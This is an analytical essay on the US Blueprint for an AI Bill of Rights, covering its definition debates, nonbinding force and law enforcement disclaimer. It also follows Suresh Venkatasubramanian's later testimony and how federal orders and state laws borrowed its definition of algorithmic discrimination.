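Contrary to his forecast, the EU settled on a definition of AI and attached binding duties to it, which the Blueprint could not do. But the borderline cases are largely the ones he had warned about. The two approaches are also more alike than he suggested, because the Act puts its heaviest duties on uses such as hiring and credit, an overlap Engler noticed at the Brookings event. Under the Act, though, a tool has to count as AI before anyone looks at its effects.

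### The Republican letter

Definitions came up again in January 2023, when Frank Lucas and James Comer, the Republican chairs of the House science and oversight committees, wrote to OSTP's new director, Arati Prabhakar. The standards agency NIST was about to publish its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that Congress had ordered and NIST had been developing since July 2021. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP’s AI Bill of Rights* quotes the chairs' complaint that the Blueprint conflicted with the framework on "fundamental issues like defining AI" and on what makes a system trustworthy. According to Akin Gump's *House GOP Leaders Voice Concerns about Conflicting Guidance on AI* (2023), they also asked whether OSTP had coordinated with NIST.

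Prabhakar replied that the two documents were "not contradictory", since the Blueprint "does not adopt a definition of AI". Her letter appeared in FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin*. She was right on that narrow point. A company could comply with both documents, which were voluntary, although it would have the nuisance of drawing up two lists, one of its AI systems and one of automated systems that affect people.

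Prabhakar cited a close partnership between OSTP and NIST. Nelson had already thanked the NIST team at the framework's launch on 26 January (Nelson (2023), in *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson*). Neither statement shows whether NIST staff commented on drafts of the Blueprint, but Venkatasubramanian's description of talks across government makes it likely that they did.

### A document that binds no one

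The technology press focused more on the Blueprint's force than on its definitions. Common Dreams (2022) reported that Khari Johnson of WIRED called the Blueprint "toothless against Big Tech". In the interview, Hendrix raised Kate Kaye's Protocol article, whose headline said the Blueprint lacked specific recommendations for AI rules.

Venkatasubramanian conceded Johnson's point. People who said the document was not binding were "absolutely correct", but OSTP had no power to make it so, and he saw it as the start of a longer process. Engler was blunter in Lawfare: "OSTP's work was never going to have teeth." He looked to the agencies instead, and listed what they were doing:

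- the FTC had proposed rules on commercial surveillance;
- the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had said that lenders must explain a refusal of credit even when an AI system made it;
- the EEOC had issued guidance on hiring software and disabled applicants;
- the housing department was leading a plan on unfair property valuations.

Engler liked the housing plan because it dealt with human appraisers as well as valuation software, which a rule about AI alone would not have done.

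The list is a better defence of the administration than of the Blueprint, because agencies had begun some of this work well before OSTP published anything. Engler had reviewed a shorter version of the list that February. On Big Tech, he told Hendrix that the government had no regulatory authority over search engines or recommendation systems, and that the White House could only urge Congress to act.

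Kaye's complaint is harder to dismiss. The technical companion sets out many specific expectations, such as testing before release and monitoring afterwards, but they mostly cover how organisations should build and use systems, and they don't specify which rules regulators should write. Engler himself wanted a list of next steps for OSTP or the White House, and the document has none.

### The title

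Engler thought that calling a large advisory paper an AI Bill of Rights was "probably a communications error" and that OSTP had taken on more than it could handle. Fred Morstatter, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told dot.LA that the name was "grandiose", though he welcomed the attention to biased algorithms.

Venkatasubramanian did not really contest this in the interview. On the podcast a year later, he explained that the team had wanted to start from people's protections and set out what any future law should achieve. He also said that "we don't talk about AI in the document at all", an exaggeration, since the text mentions AI repeatedly. His remark makes the title odder, because it includes "AI", the one term OSTP refused to define.

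He had a better defence in the Brown interview, where he mentioned the Patient's Bill of Rights. Americans use "bill of rights" for things well short of a constitutional amendment. Readers could still reasonably expect a document with that name to grant rights, and the Blueprint states on its second page that it creates no legal right that anyone could enforce against the government.

### Police and security agencies

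Engler's most serious criticism was about law enforcement. He found almost no federal work on how police and investigators use AI, and no law enforcement official spoke at the launch. He wrote that the Blueprint's principles were "especially nonbinding to law enforcement". Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House’s blueprint* called this perhaps the document's greatest limitation.

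Despite talk of an exemption, parts of the Blueprint's text cover criminal justice and policing. It lists criminal justice among its sensitive domains and asks for human consideration of high-risk decisions there. The rights that bring a system into scope include freedom from "unlawful surveillance" and "excessive punishment". One of its cautionary cases is an algorithm that repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods because it learned from their earlier arrests.

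But the Blueprint says in its opening disclaimer that its principles do not limit "any lawful activity of a government agency", including law enforcement, national security and intelligence. It adds that telling people about a system "may not be appropriate" where this would expose police sources or methods. Later it says that law enforcement may need to protect rights through "alternate mechanisms", which it does not specify. The Blueprint is voluntary, so these passages don't change anyone's legal duties, but they do signal to police agencies that the White House will not press them to follow it.

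Jerome Greco, a Legal Aid Society lawyer in New York, described at the Brookings event what that means for a defendant. Police run a picture through facial recognition, then show a witness a set of photographs that includes the match, and the witness picks it out. Greco can challenge how police showed the photographs but not the software, because prosecutors never present its result as evidence. The disclaimer weakens the protection of notice, which would at least tell the defence that police had used such a tool.

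Venkatasubramanian partly conceded the gap when he told Hendrix that law enforcement was a poorly governed area and a work in progress. He did not discuss the disclaimer, although his own example of a harmful spreadsheet, one that keeps people in jail, comes from criminal justice. Friedler was on the Brookings panel where two speakers criticized the wording, but did not respond to that point.

No public account explains who asked for the disclaimer. It may have been part of the effort to make agencies comfortable. Harlan Yu, who runs the civil rights group Upturn, said he was "extremely troubled" by it but assumed it had been politically necessary for the document to come out at all. Greco wondered whether the drafters had wanted to avoid a backlash from agencies that would have ignored the principles anyway.

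## Venkatasubramanian's later reflections on working in government

Venkatasubramanian has discussed his White House job in university interviews, on podcasts and before Congress. He was usually also arguing for a policy, and later events support some of his claims better than others.

### Design choices are policy choices

In an interview Brown University published on 4 October 2022, the day the Blueprint came out, Venkatasubramanian said that "technology design choices are policy choices, in so many ways." He said policymakers needed to learn that engineers can change a technology, and engineers that their changes affect policy.

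On 8 March 2023, Venkatasubramanian gave the Senate homeland security committee the example of a health care system that produced racially biased results because it relied on past spending (Venkatasubramanian 2023, *Hearing on AI*). A hospital's records do not directly measure which patients most need extra care, so a designer may have the software predict each patient's costs instead. Hospitals and insurers have spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software ranks the Black patients as healthier. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, whose 2019 study he cited, calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients picked for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

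Whoever chose cost as the target had in effect made a rule about who gets care, probably without noticing. A lawyer might miss the problem because the software doesn't use race, and so would a programmer who knew nothing about unequal spending.

Deirdre Mulligan, a lawyer who joined OSTP after he left, took a similar view in October 2023. In *Remarks of Principal Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer Deirdre K. Mulligan*, she praised colleagues who see both the design and the regulation of technology as essential to protecting rights. In an executive order on AI that month, President Biden told agencies to recruit AI specialists and appoint chief AI officers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration kept the chief AI officers.

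At Brown, Venkatasubramanian set up the Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign to combine research, teaching and work with community groups. He also planned a course on algorithmic fairness for the spring of 2023. Leah Rosenbloom, a doctoral student who helped establish the centre, used much more combative language than the Blueprint does, telling The Brown Daily Herald that she saw the centre as "a resistance" to technology built for profit and state control.

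The centre was running by March 2023, when he testified as its director. That month it published an article by another doctoral student, Lizzie Kumar, on how Colorado's insurance regulator proposed to prevent algorithmic discrimination in life insurance. Kumar had told the Herald that his White House experience offered "a blueprint for how to make our research high-impact". But she had co-written a paper on fair lending law before he came back, so the interest in regulation did not come only from his time in Washington.

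His research agenda has moved in the same direction. At MIT he gave a talk about what practical research on AI governance involves (Venkatasubramanian, in *Moles, Turtles, and Snakes*). The abstract of another talk, at the University of Rhode Island, lists policy guidance and the geopolitics of AI alongside a more technical subject, proxy estimation (Venkatasubramanian). In fairness research, proxy estimation usually means estimating a trait such as race when the data do not record it, to test for discrimination.

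On Emerson Collective's podcast in 2023, he described the larger aim as repairing the "algorithmic lens", his name for the habit of treating an algorithm's output as the truth. For instance, a lender who does not know how to judge a borrower lets a neural network decide what a good risk is. He wanted computer scientists to ask different questions. He had just come from a workshop with community advocates who deal with surveillance technology.

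### A hospital is not a courtroom

Venkatasubramanian also told Brown that he had learned in government how differently the same issue works from one field to another. He said that what makes sense for a medical diagnostic tool does not really work for a tool in a courtroom.

A laboratory can check a cancer-detection program against biopsies, and a doctor who doubts a result can order another test. A program that predicts whether a defendant will commit a crime if released is harder to check, because nobody finds out what defendants jailed on its predictions would have done if released. It is also trained on past arrests, which Venkatasubramanian called "irrevocably tainted" by racial injustice. A prosecutor and a defendant want different outcomes, unlike a doctor and patient, who both want the right diagnosis, so the defendant needs a way to challenge the score even if the program is accurate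 on average.

In the same interview he compared AI with drugs, cars and aircraft, which are tested before the public uses them. The comparison supports a general duty to test but offers little guidance on what each test should measure. He addressed this better in his March 2023 testimony, where he asked for independent testing before and after a system goes into use, and for whoever deploys it to set out its risks "in context".

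In the Hendrix interview of October 2022, Engler described an example that supports Venkatasubramanian's point about fields. A Trump-era order had asked agencies which kinds of AI they had authority to regulate, and Engler said only the health department took the question seriously. Its answer, which a central office could not easily have written, listed twelve statutes and showed how algorithms were changing its field through uses such as medical imaging and genomic sequencing.

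Venkatasubramanian said he left with more appreciation for the many dedicated officials who "need help and bandwidth" to make a difference. Engler gave different reasons for the poor replies to the order. He thought its timing, and perhaps its association with Trump, had given agencies little motivation to respond. The new administration, he added, then brought in people with their own problems and priorities. Both explanations may be right, since an agency rarely assigns many staff to a task it considers unimportant. Venkatasubramanian did not treat lack of time as an excuse, and told Hendrix that more pressure on the agencies would be legitimate.

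### An academic in government

Venkatasubramanian called the job "life altering" in the Brown interview and said that making policy for a whole country was hard because so many interests compete. The outline of his January 2023 episode of The Gradient Podcast lists the tensions of entering policy as an academic and the specialised skills technologists need for it. The notes to a July 2024 episode of Kevin Werbach's podcast *The Road to Accountable AI* also mention "economic and logistical challenges".

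He told Hendrix that one of the skills was knowing which questions to ask. He praised a 2021 report on AI by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, for its specific questions about governance, testing and validation. An agency can just say yes when asked whether its system is fair, but it has more trouble being vague when asked which groups of people it tested the system on and what the error rate was for each. Technical training helps in writing specific questions, but the person asking also has to know which part of the agency has the answer.

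Venkatasubramanian was changing universities the year he joined OSTP, and he left before the Blueprint came out. Nelson, also an academic, left in February 2023. When Biden told agencies to apply ideas from the Blueprint that October, neither was still at OSTP to help them. Short appointments bring in knowledge that the civil service may lack, but appointees often leave before anyone puts their work into practice.

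Leaving made some conversations easier. At OSTP he had needed lawyers in the room when he talked to regulators. On 31 January 2023 he appeared as a Brown professor at a public hearing of the EEOC, an independent commission. In *Testimony of Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, he told the commissioners that he had spent a decade studying how automated systems may produce discriminatory outcomes in employment and performance evaluation. He could now argue openly for what he wanted regulators to do, though he could no longer try out drafts on them in private.

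### A text for others to borrow

On the Emerson Collective podcast, Venkatasubramanian said that states, agencies and Congress were already taking elements from the Blueprint, as its drafters had intended. The clearest example is its definition of algorithmic discrimination. The Blueprint uses the term for cases in which an automated system helps to cause "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that put people at a disadvantage because of their race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic.

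Biden's Executive Order 14091, on racial equity, used almost the same sentence in February 2023. The main additions were "actual or perceived" before the list of characteristics and limited English proficiency in the list. The order directed agencies to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination, including when they bought or used AI. Executive Order 14110, the broader AI order of October 2023, directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum practices for federal agencies, some of them derived from the Blueprint. The practices included notice to the people affected and human review of adverse decisions.

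State legislators used the definition too:

| Measure | What it has in common with the Blueprint | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14091, February 2023 | Nearly the whole definition | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Practices for agencies that use AI | Trump revoked it the same day |
| California's Assembly Bill 331, 2023 | Nearly the whole definition | It died in committee |
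| Colorado's Senate Bill 205, 2024 | The term and much of the definition, but with "unlawful" in place of "unjustified" | The governor signed it in May 2024; legislators later delayed it |

The close wording is good evidence of borrowing, although a state may have copied the executive order or another state's bill rather than the Blueprint. Colorado's one-word change matters because if a landlord's screening tool treated people in a way that was hard to justify but that no existing law forbade, the Blueprint's definition could cover it but Colorado's would not.

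Trump revoked both orders on his first day back in office, a risk that Venkatasubramanian had pointed out on the podcast in 2023. Three days later Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under the AI order, aiming to undo whatever conflicted with his new policy.

The reversal also affected research. According to a Wired report cited in *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI* (Hendrix, 2025), NIST had told scientists working with its AI Safety Institute to stop mentioning "AI fairness" and "responsible AI". Venkatasubramanian was one of more than 200 researchers who signed a letter in response. *Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2025) states that thousands of studies have shown how biased systems can violate people's rights, even when their makers mean well. It also says that the solutions still need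 research, so the consensus it claims is about the problem. In *How Trump's AI Policy Promotes Ethnonationalism* (Hendrix, 2026), the law professor Spencer Overton went much further, arguing that the removal of safeguards against bias was part of a wider ethnonationalist programme.

In the April 2025 interview, Venkatasubramanian said he hoped that testing systems both before and after they go into use would survive. He thought testing had wide support because even people who avoided the subject of discrimination wanted it. One of his examples was California's Senate Bill 1047, on the safety of large AI models, though the governor had vetoed it in September 2024.

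When he spoke, he was waiting for OMB's new guidance to agencies, which largely confirmed what he had said. The memo, dated 3 April 2025, dropped the language on algorithmic discrimination but kept the requirements for testing before use, continued monitoring and a way to appeal. These requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a main basis for decisions about someone's civil rights or access to housing, credit or jobs. The Blueprint's method of deciding what to cover based on the effect on people had therefore outlasted the orders that cited it. Unlike the Blueprint, the memo applies only to systems that count as AI.

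Venkatasubramanian was also encouraged by the states, both Republican and Democratic, where he said work on bias and discrimination was continuing. Both parties were interested, but they disagreed on what to forbid. In June 2025, Republican-controlled Texas passed a law banning AI developed or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, under which a disparate effect alone does not prove intent. Illinois had amended its employment law to cover AI that has a discriminatory effect, whatever the employer intended. Both measures took effect on 1 January 2026, but only the Illinois approach is close to the Blueprint's.

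The borrowed definition has been less secure in Colorado, the main state to enact it. In August 2025 the state's legislators delayed the law's start from February to June 2026, which gave opponents more time to seek changes. In a December 2025 order against state AI rules, Trump said the law's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the new head of Venkatasubramanian's old office, urged Congress to adopt a single set of national rules, according to Scientific American's *The White House Wants an AI Fast Lane*. Such a law could override state statutes altogether, though they are still safer than executive orders.

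### Whether to wait for Congress

A week after the Blueprint's release, Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix there was "no point waiting for one big thing to happen." He wanted supporters to pursue voluntary guidelines, agency guidance and state rules, and to make change "bit by bit." A year later, on 24 October 2023, he told senators at the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings convened by Senator Chuck Schumer, that it was time for Congress to legislate.

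Venkatasubramanian (2023), in *The AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, based the request on conversations with executives, engineers and compliance staff. They told him that a company gains nothing from careful practices if it loses business in the short term to rivals that skip them. Without common rules or any idea what the federal government might require, they preferred to put off safeguards. At the same time, companies were spending billions on AI and rushing into new products because they felt they had to keep up.

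He named none of these companies, and businesses have an obvious interest in blaming their inaction on the lack of rules. But the explanation is plausible, and it is a problem for a voluntary document, because a bank that pays for independent audits of its lending software bears a cost that its competitors can avoid. A law requiring these audits of every bank would remove that disadvantage. He also said it was not enough for companies to "self-evaluate", and that they should show their work to an independent authority, as makers of cars and drugs do.

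The two statements seem to differ mainly because he was addressing different audiences. In October 2022 he was speaking to people who might use the Blueprint, and he said that a law such as the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act would be "great too". By March 2023 he was already asking senators to put the main ideas into law, for private companies as well as government. In October 2023 he argued that the lack of a law was holding back voluntary work. That argument seems new, and it goes further than his earlier advice, which had treated legislation as one useful route among several.

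He also told the forum that fairness and innovation do not conflict. He cited one of his own methods for reducing bias, which was in a system IBM distributed widely, and scientists' use of tools for explaining AI decisions to make discoveries in chemistry and cosmology. His third example, privacy protection in the US census, was less convincing. He said such methods let people "have our cake and eat it too", but the 2020 census protected privacy by adding random noise to its figures, and many researchers complained that this made the counts for small places less accurate. He was also too sweeping when he accused the corporations at such forums of having "sat on their hands", given what he had just said about IBM.

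Congress did not do what he asked. The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024, but that Congress ended without passing the CREATE AI Act, a bill he had backed to give more researchers access to computing power. His 2022 advice better predicted what followed, since most of the later binding rules came from states and federal agencies.

In 2023 the companies he spoke to had been waiting for Washington to set rules. By April 2025, he told Hendrix, they did not dispute the science on bias but wondered whether acting on it would put them in opposition to the administration. He discussed fairness and accountability again that July on the podcast *The Internet is Crack*, in an episode his Brown centre advertised under the title "AI Bill of Rights".
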